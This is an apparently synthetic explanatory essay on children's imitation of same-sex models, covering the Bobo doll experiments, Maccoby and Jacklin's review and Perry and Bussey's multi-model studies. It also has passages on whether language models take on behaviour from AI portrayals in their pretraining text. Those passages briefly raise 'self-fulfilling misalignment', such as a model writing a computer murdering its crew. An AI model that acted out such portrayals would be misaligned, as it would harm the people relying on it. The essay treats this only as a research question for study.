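# Children's imitation of same-sex models, and what it suggests about language models that read about AI

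## Observational learning and the question of whom children copy

Same-sex imitation means copying people of one's own sex more than people of the other sex. Psychologists have looked for it in children since 1961, when Albert Bandura and two colleagues ran their Bobo doll experiment, in which children watched a man or a woman hit an inflatable doll. If children do copy this way, this would help explain how boys and girls come to behave differently in a society where men and women already do.

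A related question has since come up about language models, the text-predicting AI systems behind today's chatbots. Their training text includes a lot of writing about AI, and they may take some of their behaviour from it.

### Learning by watching

Observational learning is learning how to do something by watching someone else do it. Psychologists call the person being watched the model, and they call it imitation when the learner then does what the model did. People learn many things by watching that they never imitate.

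After a year of watching her mother drive from the back of the car, a small child may know that the key comes first, then the mirror, then the handbrake, but she does not drive. Bandura (1971), in *Social Learning Theory*, gives a similar example of a child who learns what a driver does by watching but is too short to work the controls. The child in the car also knows that her parents would be furious if she tried. She can reproduce much more when asked (psychologists call this her learning) than she does unprompted (her performance).

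Earlier theories did not allow for this gap. In *Social Learning and Imitation* (1941), Neal Miller and John Dollard argued that a learner had to want something, see the act, perform it and then be rewarded. In their experiments, a model walked to one of two boxes, and the observer got a reward for going to the same one. Observers did learn to follow, and later followed other models in new situations. Bandura objected that they had learned only where to go, and that a light above the correct box would have worked just as well as the model. He also pointed out that people often watch something, get no reward, and do it for the first time weeks later, which means they learned it before performing it, contrary to the theory. The theory also can't explain how children learn to talk, since nobody could teach a child to do so by waiting for random noises and rewarding the right ones.

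An experiment that Bandura published in 1965 shows the difference between learning a behavior and performing it. According to the University of Texas at El Paso's teaching page *Albert Bandura*, children watched a model attack the doll and then saw the model receive a reward, a punishment or neither. When the children could play freely, those who had seen the punishment copied less of the aggression than the others. Then the experimenters offered every child stickers and juice for showing what the model had done, and the three groups did equally well. The children who saw the punishment had learned as much as the others, but free play alone would not have shown this.

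Boys and girls also differ more in what they copy than in what they learn. In *Social Cognitive Theory of Gender Development and Differentiation*, Bussey and Bandura (1999) note that boys copy aggressive models more than girls do, but tests of what the children learned find few differences between the sexes, if any. Boys also learn a lot about running a home by watching their mothers, but rarely do any of it. So a girl who does not copy a man may still have learned what he did.

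Bandura splits observational learning into four processes, and Bussey and Bandura keep all four. The learner has to attend to the model and notice the parts of the behavior that matter. She has to retain what she saw, which people do partly in images and partly in words. (Bandura's example is a route through a maze, which is far easier to remember as "right, left, right, right, left" than as a series of pictures.) She needs the physical skill to reproduce the act. She also needs a reason to do it, whether a reward she expects, a reward she has seen someone else get, or her own approval of herself. If any of these processes fails, the child does not copy the model, so it is hard to tell from a negative result in an imitation experiment which one failed.

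On Bussey and Bandura's account, observational learning goes beyond mimicry because people who watch several examples of a kind of behaviour extract the rule behind them and can then produce new behaviour that fits it. A girl who has seen many women comfort babies might comfort a crying friend in a way she has never seen anyone use. Bandura also thought the basic process was the same whether the learner met the behaviour in live action, pictures or words, although he added that words often carry less information than a demonstration.

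### Why a model's sex might matter

Bandura and the psychologists who built on his work argued that rewards give children a reason to copy one sex more than the other. The early steps of their argument are fairly uncontroversial.

People react to the same act differently depending on who does it. According to Bussey and Bandura, children get approval for activities that their society links to their own sex, and disapproval or even punishment for activities it links to the other. Fathers, for instance, react more negatively than mothers when their sons play with toys meant for girls. These consequences come from other people rather than from the activity itself, as playing with a doll does a boy no harm.

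Over time, a boy can notice that what happens to other boys is a fairly good guide to what will happen to him, and a better one than what happens to girls. He learns much more about his own prospects from seeing a boy laughed at for skipping rope than from seeing a girl praised for it. Bussey and Perry (1982), in *Same-Sex Imitation*, describe this in terms of learning theory: children find out that the "reinforcement contingencies" they face (which acts bring reward and which bring punishment) tend to be like those that other people of their sex face.

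It then makes sense for the child to use a model's sex as a guide, but he first has to learn from many people which acts go with which sex. Bussey and Perry give an example. If a child sees 80% of the males around him respond to a situation in a certain way, and only 5% of the females, he is likely to remember the response as masculine. The 80% is the within-sex agreement, the share of models of one sex who make the same choice. The gap of 75 percentage points between males and females is the between-sex contrast. Agreement alone would not be enough, because if 80% of the females also responded that way, the child would learn nothing about what is masculine, even though the males agreed with one another just as much.

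In the last step, performance, boys become more likely to do what they have stored as masculine, and girls what they have stored as feminine, although children of both sexes may have learned both kinds of behavior. The theory therefore predicts a much larger sex difference in what children choose to do than in what they can show an experimenter who offers them a prize.

Bussey and Bandura add that the rewards do not have to keep coming from other people. Adults also tell children directly what suits a boy or a girl. Children use this and the rewards to form their own standards, and eventually judge themselves by them. An eight-year-old boy may therefore avoid dolls even when he is alone. This account seems true to life, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because a child who copies his own sex when nobody is there to reward him no longer counts as evidence against it.

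The whole argument faced a serious objection from the experimental evidence. Eleanor Maccoby and Carol Jacklin reviewed the research on sex differences in 1974 and concluded that it did not support a general tendency in children to prefer models of their own sex. Bussey and Perry replied that most of the experiments had shown each child only one model, male or female. A child who sees one model has nobody to compare the model with and little reason to think that the model's sex is relevant to the task, and many children simply copy whoever is there. This reply is reasonable, but it would be worth little if experiments with several models had given the same weak results.

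### Three different claims

The claim that children copy their own sex can mean at least three things, and much of the dispute comes from people using evidence for one meaning to argue for another.

Children may copy same-sex models because those models resemble them. If this resemblance claim is right, one man should be enough to influence a boy, whatever other men do. Meltzoff and Williamson, in a handbook chapter on imitation in infancy, also connect copying with the sense that other people are "like me". But their account is nearly the reverse of the resemblance claim, because in it imitation helps to produce that sense of likeness. It is also little help in predicting which of two adults a child would copy.

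Same-sex imitation can also mean that children copy what most people of their own sex do. Under this majority claim, a boy gives little weight to one man, who might be unusual, but a lot to several men who agree with each other and differ from the women. A single model's influence depends on typicality, meaning how far that person usually behaves as others of the same sex do. The social learning argument depends on this claim and treats a model's sex as important only as information about what other people will approve of.

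It can also mean that children copy acts they already consider appropriate for their sex. On this labelling claim, the sex of the person they copy hardly matters. Gender schema theory, which explains children's behaviour through their organised knowledge of the sexes, makes a similar claim. In its best-known illustration, which Bussey and Bandura quote from Carol Martin and Charles Halverson, a girl who knows that dolls are for girls and that she is a girl concludes that "dolls are for me". She might well copy a man who dresses a doll and ignore a woman who plays with a toy lorry.

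A boy who already thinks of flowers as something for women might see one man arranging them. If he copies people who resemble him, he should be inclined to join in. If he copies what most men do, he will discount the man as untypical. If he goes by labels, he will leave the flowers alone and give the man little thought. Labels can't guide him if he is choosing between two fruit drinks that nobody associates with either sex. If four men pick one drink and four women pick the other, the resemblance and majority claims both predict that he will follow the men. With only one man and one woman, the resemblance claim still predicts that he will follow the man, but the majority claim predicts very little.

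The claims are hard to separate in ordinary life because children can learn labels from the behavior they observe. In Bussey and Perry's example, the child comes to think of an act as masculine because of the 80% and the 5%. An experiment can't separate the effect of the label from the effect of the majority if it uses trucks and dolls. It has to use objects that children have no prior views about.

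Knowing that an act is "for girls" does not by itself make a girl want to do it. Bussey and Bandura make the same point about old age, noting that people who come to see themselves as elderly do not eagerly take up the unflattering behaviour that the stereotype assigns to the old. They also cite evidence that boys and girls know the stereotypes about equally well but differ in how strongly they prefer the activities and models of their own sex, which would be hard to explain by knowledge alone. In 1966, the developmental psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg proposed that children are motivated to act consistently with their sex once they reach gender constancy, the understanding that a person's sex stays the same over time and across changes of appearance. Bussey and Bandura think the motive lies instead in the consequences that children expect, from others and from themselves.

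### The question about language models

Developers build a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the first and largest, the model learns to predict a large body of text piece by piece, and in doing so picks up grammar, facts and writing styles. The resulting model can continue almost any document but is not yet much of an assistant. Post-training turns it into one by teaching it to answer questions, follow instructions and decline some requests. Heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article on an international scientific review, attributes a growing part of recent progress in AI to post-training.

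Pretraining text contains many AI portrayals, which are factual or fictional descriptions of how AI systems behave. These include novels about rebellious computers, as well as news stories and research papers about what might go wrong. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ask whether a language model will behave badly if its training text mostly shows AI behaving badly, a possibility they call self-fulfilling misalignment.

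It is not obvious whether a language model treats those passages as descriptions of its own kind. A child's family tells her that she is a girl long before she has any theory about girls, but a language model gets no such direct label in pretraining. It learns to predict text about surgeons, pirates and robots in the same way, and the task does not single out the robots as the model's own kind. After post-training, it answers in the role of an AI assistant, and users address it as one. The portrayals of AI might then shape what it does, as might the much larger body of text about helpful people.

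The distinction between learning and performance also applies to language models. A capable model can write a convincing scene in which a computer murders the crew, so it has learned the pattern. Researchers still need to test whether the pattern affects its behaviour as an assistant, when nobody has asked for a story. If it does, they would also need to find out whether a single vivid portrayal of AI is enough, or whether it takes a large majority of portrayals that agree with one another and differ from how people are portrayed in the same text.

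## Experiments with one male or one female model

The simplest test of same-sex imitation is to have a man and a woman do the same thing, show each child only one of them, and measure how much the child copies. Psychologists ran many of these single-model experiments in the 1960s and early 1970s.

The most famous of these experiments is the Bobo doll study, *Transmission of Aggression Through Imitation of Aggressive Models* (Bandura, Ross and Ross, 1961). People remember it for its findings about aggression, but it also tested whether children copy models of their own sex more than models of the other sex. Introductory accounts often report that they do, though the results in the original paper are much less clear.

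### The 1961 Bobo doll experiment

Bandura and his colleagues expected children to develop a stronger habit of copying people of their own sex because parents reward boys and girls for different things. They also predicted that boys would copy aggression more than girls, because they considered it strongly masculine, and that the gap would be widest among children who had watched a man. Both predictions favor imitation when a boy watches a violent man, but they conflict when a girl watches a violent woman, because she shares the woman's sex but is expected to copy aggression less.

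The children were 36 boys and 36 girls from the Stanford University Nursery School, aged 37 to 69 months, with an average age of 52 months. Twenty-four watched an aggressive adult, 24 watched a quiet one, and 24 were controls who watched nobody. Each set of 24 that watched an adult was split by the child's sex and the adult's sex, making eight groups of six in all. One man and one woman played all the adult parts.

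The groups were small enough that a few unusually aggressive children could have skewed the results, so the experimenter and a nursery teacher first rated the children on five-point scales for physical aggression, verbal aggression, aggression toward objects, and restraint when provoked. Both rated 51 of the children, and their scores agreed closely (a correlation of 0.89). The researchers then sorted the children into sets of three with similar scores and randomly assigned one child from each set to see an aggressive adult, one to see a quiet adult, and one to see no adult.

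Each child came into the experimental room alone and sat at a small table in one corner to make pictures with potato prints and stickers. The adult went to the opposite corner, which had a construction set, a mallet and a five-foot inflatable Bobo doll. A quiet adult built with the construction set and ignored the doll. An aggressive adult did the same for about a minute and then attacked the doll.

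Bandura and colleagues wanted the adult to perform acts that a child would rarely do without having seen them. Any small child might punch a large inflatable doll, so they did not count punching as imitation. The adult laid the doll on its side, sat on it and punched it repeatedly in the nose, then picked it up and hit it on the head with the mallet, tossed it in the air and kicked it about the room. The adult repeated this about three times, making remarks such as "Sock him in the nose" and "Pow" in between. After ten minutes the experimenter came back and took the child away.

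The test took place in a different building, and many of the children thought they had left the nursery school. First the experimenter annoyed them slightly. She let each child start playing with attractive toys, including a fire engine, a jet plane and a doll with a wardrobe, and after about two minutes said that these were her very best toys and she was saving them for other children. The researchers did this partly because earlier work suggested that watching aggression can make the watcher less aggressive for a while, and partly to see whether children who had watched a quiet adult would stay calm when provoked.

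The child then spent 20 minutes in the next room and could play with anything there. The room contained a three-foot Bobo doll, a mallet, two dart guns and a ball with a painted face that hung from the ceiling. It also had a tea set, crayons, dolls, bears, cars and plastic farm animals. The experimenter sat in a corner doing paperwork, because some of the children would not have stayed alone. Observers behind a one-way mirror scored what the child did in each of 240 five-second intervals.

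The man who had played the male model scored all 72 sessions. He knew which children had watched him, and he could easily have guessed many of the other children's conditions, because all but two of the 24 children who saw an aggressive adult performed the unusual acts afterward and hardly any others did. A second observer independently scored half the sessions and agreed with him very closely, which is reassuring about the counts of mallet blows, since these are hard to miscount. Even so, someone else should ideally have done the scoring, because he was one of the two models being compared.

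Children in the experiment who had watched an aggressive adult copied much of what they saw, while the other children did almost none of it. About a third of those who had seen the aggressive adult also repeated harmless remarks such as "He sure is a tough fella", and no child in the other groups did. None of these children had been rewarded for copying the adult or had seen the adult rewarded.

### What boys and girls copied from the man and the woman

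The averages for the children who saw an aggressive adult, with the controls alongside, are as follows.

| Imitation score | After the woman | After the man | No model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical aggression, girls | 5.5 | 7.2 | 1.2 |
| Physical aggression, boys | 12.4 | 25.8 | 2.0 |
| Verbal aggression, girls | 13.7 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| Verbal aggression, boys | 4.3 | 12.7 | 1.7 |

A score of 25.8 comes to roughly two minutes of copied violence in a 20-minute session.

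Boys copied the man's physical aggression about twice as much as the woman's, as we would expect if children prefer to imitate their own sex. Girls copied slightly more of the man's physical aggression than the woman's, but a gap of 1.7 between two groups of six girls means very little. Both boys and girls copied verbal aggression much more from the model of their own sex, and girls repeated the woman's phrases almost seven times as often as the man's.

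Three of the four comparisons of averages fit same-sex imitation, but Bandura and colleagues report no significance test of whether boys or girls imitated one model more than the other. They do report that, after watching the man, boys showed more physical imitation than girls (t = 2.07) and more verbal imitation (t = 2.51), where t measures the size of a difference relative to the scatter in the scores. Both tests compare boys with girls who watched the same model, whereas same-sex imitation is a claim about how children of one sex respond to male and female models.

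Boys and girls may differ for reasons unrelated to whom they watched. After seeing the aggressive man, boys played aggressively with the dart guns more than girls did, with averages of 15.9 and 4.5, a significant difference. But the man never touched a gun, and the gap was nearly the same among the controls, who had seen no model, with averages of 14.3 for boys and 3.7 for girls. The boys already liked shooting things, so the result would have been much the same if the children had not watched the man.

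Physical imitation is slightly harder to dismiss, since the control group did hardly any of it. Still, a boy who enjoys rough play has more reason to copy a new way of hitting a doll than a girl who would rather colour, whatever the model's sex. Across both models, boys copied more physical aggression than girls.

Answering the question requires a test of the interaction between the child's sex and the model's, which checks whether the gap between the man's influence and the woman's differs between boys and girls. For verbal aggression, boys copied the man 8.4 points more than the woman, and girls copied the woman 11.7 points more than the man. These differences would be good evidence of same-sex imitation if they were reliable. For physical aggression, boys copied the man 13.4 points more than the woman, and girls copied him 1.7 points more. An interaction test on the physical aggression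 figures could be significant even though neither sex copied the woman more, so it would not establish same-sex imitation in girls.

Bandura and his colleagues did not run an overall test of this kind. Most children in the quiet and control groups scored zero, so the scores were too lopsided for the usual analysis, and the rank-based methods the researchers used instead could not test the interaction. They wrote that the averages suggested an interaction and that it was clearer for the man than for the woman. After watching the woman, girls copied more verbal aggression than boys (13.7 against 4.3), but with six children in a group and widely scattered scores, this difference was not significant.

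A comparison of six children with six others will reliably detect a difference only if it is very large, around 1.8 standard deviations, which is about the average difference in height between men and women. In a two-sided test at the 5% level, t has to reach about 2.23, so the result for verbal imitation (2.51) is significant but the result for physical imitation (2.07) is not. The researchers had predicted the direction in advance, which makes a more lenient one-sided test defensible, but the physical imitation result is fragile because its significance depends on that choice.

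### Why hitting a doll was a poor choice of act

Even with a thousand children, the results for physical aggression would be hard to interpret, because most children already think of hitting as something that men and boys do.

When a boy copies the man, the experiment can't show whether he is copying someone who resembles him or doing something he already considers right for a boy, in a new way the man has shown him. A girl who does not copy the woman may have no interest in models of her own sex, or she may have a fairly strong tendency to copy women but a stronger sense that girls don't hit. Free play measures only what a child chooses to do, so she may also have learned the whole routine perfectly well.

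A child who thinks of hitting as masculine will think it odd for a woman to hit, and the children's comments show that some of them did. One said of the woman that "Ladies are supposed to act like ladies", and another remarked that she had been acting just like a man. The children spoke more approvingly of the man. A boy announced that he wanted to sock like Al, and a girl called the man "a good fighter like Daddy". The two adults performed the same acts, but to the children the man was behaving normally and the woman was not. A boy who copied the man more might have been responding to that difference, rather than to any likeness between himself and the man.

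Bandura and colleagues noticed much of this. They suggested that both boys and girls tend to copy the man when the behaviour is strongly masculine, such as physical aggression. When it is less clearly tied to one sex, as with verbal aggression, they suggested that children copy the adult of their own sex. This explanation fits all eight averages for the children who saw an aggressive adult, but the researchers proposed it after seeing those averages, so the averages can't be used to test it.

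The results with quiet adults are some further evidence that the man had a general influence on both sexes. Children who had watched the quiet man were less aggressive than the controls on several measures, while those who had watched the quiet woman did not differ from the controls on any. Girls' average score for kinds of aggression that nobody had modelled was 1.4 after the quiet man, 7.2 after the quiet woman and 6.1 with no model. If children mainly followed their own sex, the woman should have calmed the girls more than the man did.

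In an earlier experiment, in 1959, Judy Rosenblith also found that men influenced young children more than women did. She wondered whether children were more interested in pleasing men because men were scarce in schools. If so, a man would be a powerful model for both boys and girls in a nursery, which would look like same-sex imitation to a researcher who studied only the boys.

One man and one woman played all the parts, so differences in how children imitated them may have had causes other than their sex. The man may have been more energetic, for example, or funnier, or better with a mallet. The researchers acknowledged that they were assuming the sex of the two adults was what mattered, and that their data could not test this. Testing it would have required more male and female models. Recruiting more children would not have helped, since they would all have watched the same two people.

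### The film study and other experiments

In 1963 the same three researchers published a follow-up, *Imitation of Film-Mediated Aggressive Models*. Some children watched a film of the man or the woman attacking the doll, and others watched a cartoon-like film of a cat attacking it. The comparison groups, who saw live adults or nobody, have the same averages as in 1961 on many measures, so the new evidence about the model's sex comes from the children who saw a man or a woman on film.

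Those children did not repeat the earlier pattern. Boys who saw the filmed woman averaged 34.3 for imitative aggression, physical and verbal together, while boys who saw the filmed man averaged only 13.3, the opposite of what same-sex imitation predicts. Girls averaged 10.0 after the woman and 8.0 after the man. Nothing in the theory explains why boys would imitate the man more when the models were live but the woman more when they were on film. With groups of six, the most likely explanation is that a few very lively boys happened to be in the same group. But if chance can produce a gap of 21 points in favour of the woman on film, it could also have produced much of the gap in favour of the man in the live condition.

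The clearest effect of the model's sex in the film study was that children who watched the man did more aggressive gun play than those who watched the woman. Neither adult had used a gun, so this can't be imitation. The man may have made the children feel freer to play roughly, but that would be a different effect from imitating a model of the same sex.

Experimenters can get around the problem of masculine acts by varying the act as well as the model. In *Effects of Model's Sex on Imitative Behavior in Kindergarten Children*, Minami showed each child a model of the same or the opposite sex whose behaviour was neutral, appropriate for the child's sex or inappropriate for it. Children copied inappropriate behaviour more from a model of their own sex than from one of the other sex, so a boy, for example, was more willing to do something girlish after seeing a male do it than after seeing a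 female do it.

This is better evidence for an effect of the model's sex than anything in the Bobo doll experiments. If children considered only whether an act was for boys or for girls, it should not have mattered who performed it. The result also makes sense, because a boy who sees another boy do a girlish thing and get away with it learns something about his own chances, which he would not learn from watching a girl. But this explains same-sex imitation mainly where a child expects disapproval. If children simply copied whoever resembled them, they should show the same preference with neutral behaviour too, and the result Minami reports concerns inappropriate behaviour. Boys who had watched a male model also showed more inappropriate behaviour than girls who had watched a female model, which is surprising because boys usually get into much more trouble for it.

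Children of the same sex also differ from one another. *Observational Learning in Children* (Perry and Perry, 1975) examined the child's own sex-role behaviour along with the sex of the model. A girl who often plays football with her brothers may have more reason to watch men closely than a girl who does not. If so, an average over all girls could show no preference even though many individual girls had one, some for women and others for men. That possibility makes such an average harder to interpret. It also weakens the original theory a little, because the child's interests would explain some of the imitation that the theory attributes to the child's sex.

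### Maccoby and Jacklin's review

By 1974 there were enough of these experiments for Maccoby and Jacklin to draw a general conclusion in *The Psychology of Sex Differences*. When children could copy either a man or a woman, those under six or seven, at least, did not typically choose the one of their own sex, and their choices looked close to random.

They added a more damaging argument about timing. Boys and girls already differ in their toys and games at three or four. If they don't start to prefer models of their own sex until several years later, that preference can't have produced the early differences, and imitation could at most strengthen them afterwards.

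A negative verdict should count for less if the experiments were unlikely to detect a real effect. Suppose that children do copy their own sex more, by half a standard deviation, which would be a respectable effect in psychology. An experiment with 12 children in each of two groups would detect it only about one time in five. A reviewer could read many such experiments, find mostly negative results, and wrongly conclude that there is no effect. Small samples are a weaker explanation for results that point the other way, like the filmed woman's influence on boys, because a real effect should at least make the averages lean in its direction across enough experiments.

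### Perry and Bussey's reply

In 1979 David Perry and Kay Bussey argued that Maccoby and Jacklin had given up on same-sex imitation too early. They said that a child who sees only one model has little reason to treat the model's sex as relevant, so children who see a man and children who see a woman both copy a lot, and the researcher finds no difference. Bussey and Perry restated this objection in 1982.

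They also thought these experiments were unlike ordinary life, where children see how often each sex does something. A child who watches one woman hit one doll has no frequencies to compare. On this view, the experimenters didn't find same-sex imitation because they had left out the information it depends on.

This criticism of the method is partly right. A girl who watches one woman choose pineapple juice can't tell whether the woman chose it because she is a woman, because she is thirsty, or because of her personal taste. If the girl then chooses pineapple no more often than a boy would, that tells us very little about whether girls copy women.

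The criticism fits the Bobo doll experiment much less well. The child who complained that ladies should act like ladies had seen only one model, but he still treated her sex as relevant because he could compare her with other ladies he had met. The scores also varied enough to leave room for a difference. Nearly all the children copied something, but the group averages ranged from 2.0 to 13.7 for verbal imitation and from 5.5 to 25.8 for physical imitation.

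A single-model experiment has a problem whatever act the researcher chooses. If children already connect the act with men or with women, they will notice the model's sex, but nobody can separate the model's influence from what the children already thought of the act. If the act is neutral, their earlier opinions don't interfere, but they have much less reason to care whether the model is a man or a woman. Minami came closer than most to solving this by having models of both sexes perform the same inappropriate acts. Even then, a child may have been reacting to how strange it was for that model to perform that act.

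The reply also weakens the resemblance claim, since a boy can see that a model is a man without comparing him with three others. Perry and Bussey's argument that he needs to see several therefore implies that resemblance alone has little effect, and on this point they and Maccoby and Jacklin agree more than the tone of the dispute suggests. The argument does protect the majority claim, that children follow what most people of their own sex do, because experiments with one model had hardly tested it.

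If the single-model experiments were insensitive, they can't show that young children lack a preference for imitating their own sex, and Maccoby and Jacklin's case loses its main support. But this does less to answer the timing argument. Somebody would still have to find the preference in children of three or four, because that is the age when the early differences need explaining. The children in Bussey and Perry's own 1982 experiment were nearly nine on average.

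Finding that a test was weak does not show that a stronger one would have come out positive. To establish that, Perry and Bussey needed several men and several women, so that no one model's personality could decide the result. They also needed objects that children had no reason to think of as masculine or feminine until they saw who chose them.

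## Experiments with several models who agree or disagree

In a multiple-model design, each child sees several people of one or both sexes, and so can notice what the men have in common and how they differ from the women. Single-model designs didn't give children this chance. Perry and Bussey published two multiple-model experiments in 1979, in a paper whose title ended with the words "Imitation is alive and well". Bussey and Perry published another experiment, run in Brisbane, in 1982.

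The 1979 paper also changed the theory. Perry and Bussey proposed that a boy becomes masculine by copying a summary of what men do, whereas in older accounts he copied individual men, above all his father.

### How counting could lead to copying

Once a boy has stored an act as male, based on percentages like the 80% and 5% in Bussey and Perry's illustration, he doesn't need to remember who any of the men were. He copies the act because he expects the same rewards and punishments as other boys. For this last claim, Bussey and Perry cite their own 1976 work on models who share the observer's rewards and punishments.

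Parents matter less on this account than one might expect. A boy whose father cooks every evening should still classify cooking as female if hardly any other man he knows cooks, because his father is only one man among many. But he may have seen his father cook a thousand times and his uncle refuse to cook only twice. Bussey and Perry base their percentages on people rather than occasions, and they don't explain why a child would count that way.

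The child also has to sort people by sex, though he could instead sort them by age or by whether they are family. Grace, David and Ryan ran three experiments, with 62, 32 and 64 preschoolers, in which the models were boys, girls, men and women. The children paid equal attention to the categories of model being compared, but they copied each category more or less depending on how much it was emphasized. So a child can watch men and women equally closely and still make little use of the difference between them until something makes it seem relevant.

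### A worked example

Simple arithmetic shows why several models might influence a child more than a single model does. It is only an illustration, and Perry and Bussey did not propose it.

Suppose a child has watched n men, k of whom chose a certain drink, and estimates how often men choose it as (k + 1)/(n + 2). This is the same as adding two imaginary men, one who chose the drink and one who didn't. A child who has seen no men starts at one half, and a child who has seen one man choose the drink moves to two thirds, which is more sensible than concluding that all men choose it. The child makes the same estimate for women and divides the men's figure by the women's. If the ratio is 5, the child estimates that men choose the drink five times as often as women do, and if it is 1, that both choose it equally often.

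| Who chose the drink | Estimate for men | Estimate for women | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One man; the child saw no women | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1.33 |
| One man, but not the one woman | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2 |
| Four of four men, none of four women | 5/6 | 1/6 | 5 |
| Three of four men, one of four women | 4/6 | 2/6 | 2 |
| Two of four men, two of four women | 3/6 | 3/6 | 1 |
| Four of four men, four of four women | 5/6 | 5/6 | 1 |

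The single-model design, at the top, has a ratio of 1.33, so a child who sees one man choose pineapple juice has only slight evidence that it is a man's drink. Perry and Bussey criticized single-model experiments for this reason.

Adding one woman who chooses something else raises the ratio to 2. Agreement within each sex is perfect, because each has only one model, and the contrast between the sexes is at its maximum of 100 percentage points. With four men and four women, the agreement and contrast are the same, but the ratio rises from 2 to 5, entirely because there are more models. In general, if n men all choose the drink and n women all refuse it, the ratio is n + 1.

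If one man and one woman then choose differently from the others of their sex, the ratio falls from 5 to 2, and this child learns no more from all eight people than from seeing only one man and one woman. If all eight people choose the drink, the men all agree, but the ratio is 1 because the women agree with them.

The number of models still matters when the percentages stay fixed. With rates of 80% and 5%, men do something 16 times as often as women. A child who sees 16 of 20 men and one of 20 women do it gets a ratio of 8.5. With 100 of each sex and the same percentages, the ratio rises to 13.5.

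A child who brings experience into the laboratory does not start at one half, which helps explain how children reacted in the Bobo doll study. Suppose a girl has seen eight out of ten men play roughly but only one out of ten women, so her ratio for rough play is 4.5. She then watches a woman hit an inflatable doll with a mallet. The count for women rises to two out of eleven and the ratio falls to 3.25, so she still thinks of rough play as mostly male. It makes sense that some children in the study commented on how odd the woman was and did not conclude that ladies hit dolls.

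Some of these results depend on dividing one estimate by the other. If three of four men and none of four women choose the drink, the ratio of the estimates is 4. If all four men and one of four women choose it, the ratio is 2.5. The gap between the sexes is 75 percentage points in both cases, so a child who subtracted instead of dividing would treat them alike. Whether real children do anything like either calculation is an open question.

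### The two experiments of 1979

Perry and Bussey's first experiment had 48 boys and 48 girls, aged eight to nine, and varied how much the models of one sex agreed with each other. Bussey and Bandura report that children copied a behavior more when more of the same-sex models did it. They don't give the size of this effect or say what the models of the other sex did as agreement fell.

The result counts against the simplest version of the resemblance claim, that a boy copies a man just because the man is like him. The same-sex models resembled the children no matter how much the models agreed with one another, but the children's copying depended on that agreement.

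The results are still consistent with a slightly more careful version of this explanation, in which each man has a small influence on a boy's choice and these influences add up. Four men who all choose pineapple would have four times the influence of one. If three choose pineapple and one chooses orange, the net influence towards pineapple would be that of two men, and if they split evenly there would be none. Copying would then rise with agreement, as it did, even if the boy had never compared men with women or remembered any behaviour as male. This would also explain why experiments with one man found so little, since one man's influence might be too weak to detect in a small group.

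Perry and Bussey's second experiment is more useful here because it tested whether children copy an adult who they believe acts typically for the child's own sex. The participants were 42 boys and 42 girls, all aged eight. If a man influences a boy just by being male, an eccentric man should influence him as much as an ordinary one. But a boy who copies what men in general do should follow the ordinary man, whose behaviour is a good guide to other men's, and largely ignore the eccentric.

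In summarising the 1979 work, Bussey and Perry report that children prefer same-sex models to other-sex models when they know that the models usually behave as expected for their sex. Bussey and Bandura likewise write that models have more influence when they are typical of their sex. This supports the majority claim, that children copy what most people of their own sex do. It also gives a better reason for the weak results with one man or one woman than the small number alone, because those children were watching a stranger and could not know whether that person was typical.

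Children might, however, distrust an eccentric because someone who keeps choosing differently from everyone around him may seem to have poor judgement, whatever his sex. An experiment could separate this explanation from the majority claim by including a woman who regularly chooses as the men do. Her choices would be unusual for a woman but a good guide to what men choose. If children only wanted to know what men do, a boy should copy her more readily than he copies an eccentric man. Bussey and Perry's summary is about models who act as their own sex usually does, so it does not settle whether he would.

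### The Brisbane experiment

By 1982, Bussey and Perry considered it established that children copy models of their own sex under the right conditions, and they wanted to know why. A boy who picks what the boys picked may want to be like other boys, or he may just want to avoid being like the girls. When boys choose one thing and girls another, both motives lead to the same choice, so the usual experiment can't separate them.

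The participants were 24 boys and 24 girls from a school in a middle-class suburb of Brisbane, with an average age of eight years and eleven months. The models were four boys and four girls who were nearly three years older. All eight models appeared in a videotape in which an experimenter held up 18 objects one at a time and asked four of the models whether they liked each one.

The objects came in six categories of three, such as orange, pineapple and grapefruit juice. In each category, four boys gave their opinion of one object, four girls of another, and two boys and two girls of the third. Each group of four always agreed. Bussey and Perry called these objects masculine, feminine and neutral respectively. They made several tapes, so that the same juice was masculine for some children and feminine or neutral for others, and a general preference for pineapple, for example, could not produce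 the result.

Asking only four of the eight models about each object was the clever part of the design. If all eight had answered, the boys would have liked a masculine object and the girls would have disliked it, so a child who chose it might have been agreeing with the boys or defying the girls. With four answering, the boys could approve of an object while the girls expressed no view of it. Exactly four models also approved of each object, so children who just followed the crowd would have had no reason to prefer one object to another.

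After the tape, the children looked at slides that each showed two objects from the same category. Six slides paired a masculine object with a feminine one, six a masculine with a neutral one, and six a feminine with a neutral one. A control group saw the slides without the tape. Its preferences were within about three percentage points of an even split on every pairing, so the objects had been neutral before the tape.

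On the six slides that paired masculine with feminine objects, Bussey and Perry counted the choices that matched the boys on the tape and subtracted those that matched the girls. Boys who had seen the tape averaged 4.83, or about 5.4 minus 0.6, so they agreed with the boys on the tape about 90% of the time. The girls averaged 4.50 in the other direction, so they agreed with the girls on the tape about 88% of the time.

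The same conversion works for the other slides. Each row below gives the share of choices that went to the object with more support from the child's own sex.

| Own-sex models behind each object | Boys | Girls |
|---|---|---|
| Four against none | 90% | 88% |
| Four against two | 75% | 74% |
| Two against none | 93% | 49% |

The top row is strong evidence of same-sex imitation. Bussey and Perry tested whether the tape moved boys and girls in opposite directions, an interaction that the Bobo doll researchers could not test. It did, and chance would produce an effect this large less than once in a thousand experiments (F = 46.82). Children who had seen the tape also differed clearly from children of the same sex who had not (t = 5.10 for boys, t = 4.59 for girls). Each average came from only about a dozen children, but that was enough to detect an effect this large.

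The 90% figure measures how consistently the children chose, not how much they cared. A boy with no opinion about pineapple and orange juice still had to pick one, and a very slight leaning towards whatever the boys picked could decide all six of his answers. He would then look as committed as a boy who would hate to drink the girls' juice. In the Bobo doll study, children could copy a little, a lot or not at all, and they had other toys to play with. A forced choice between trivial things is a much more sensitive test, and part of the difference between the 1961 and 1982 results probably comes from that rather than from the number of models.

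The procedure also drew attention to sex. For 12 of the 18 objects, an adult called on four boys or four girls, which suggests that sex matters. A bright nine-year-old could work out that the game was about boys and girls and answer accordingly. The control group doesn't rule this out, because those children never saw the tape. Bussey and Perry found that the experimenter's sex made no difference, but a child could have guessed the point of the game with either a man or a woman. Grace and colleagues' results add to this concern, because they found that emphasizing a category affected children's copying.

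### What the children remembered

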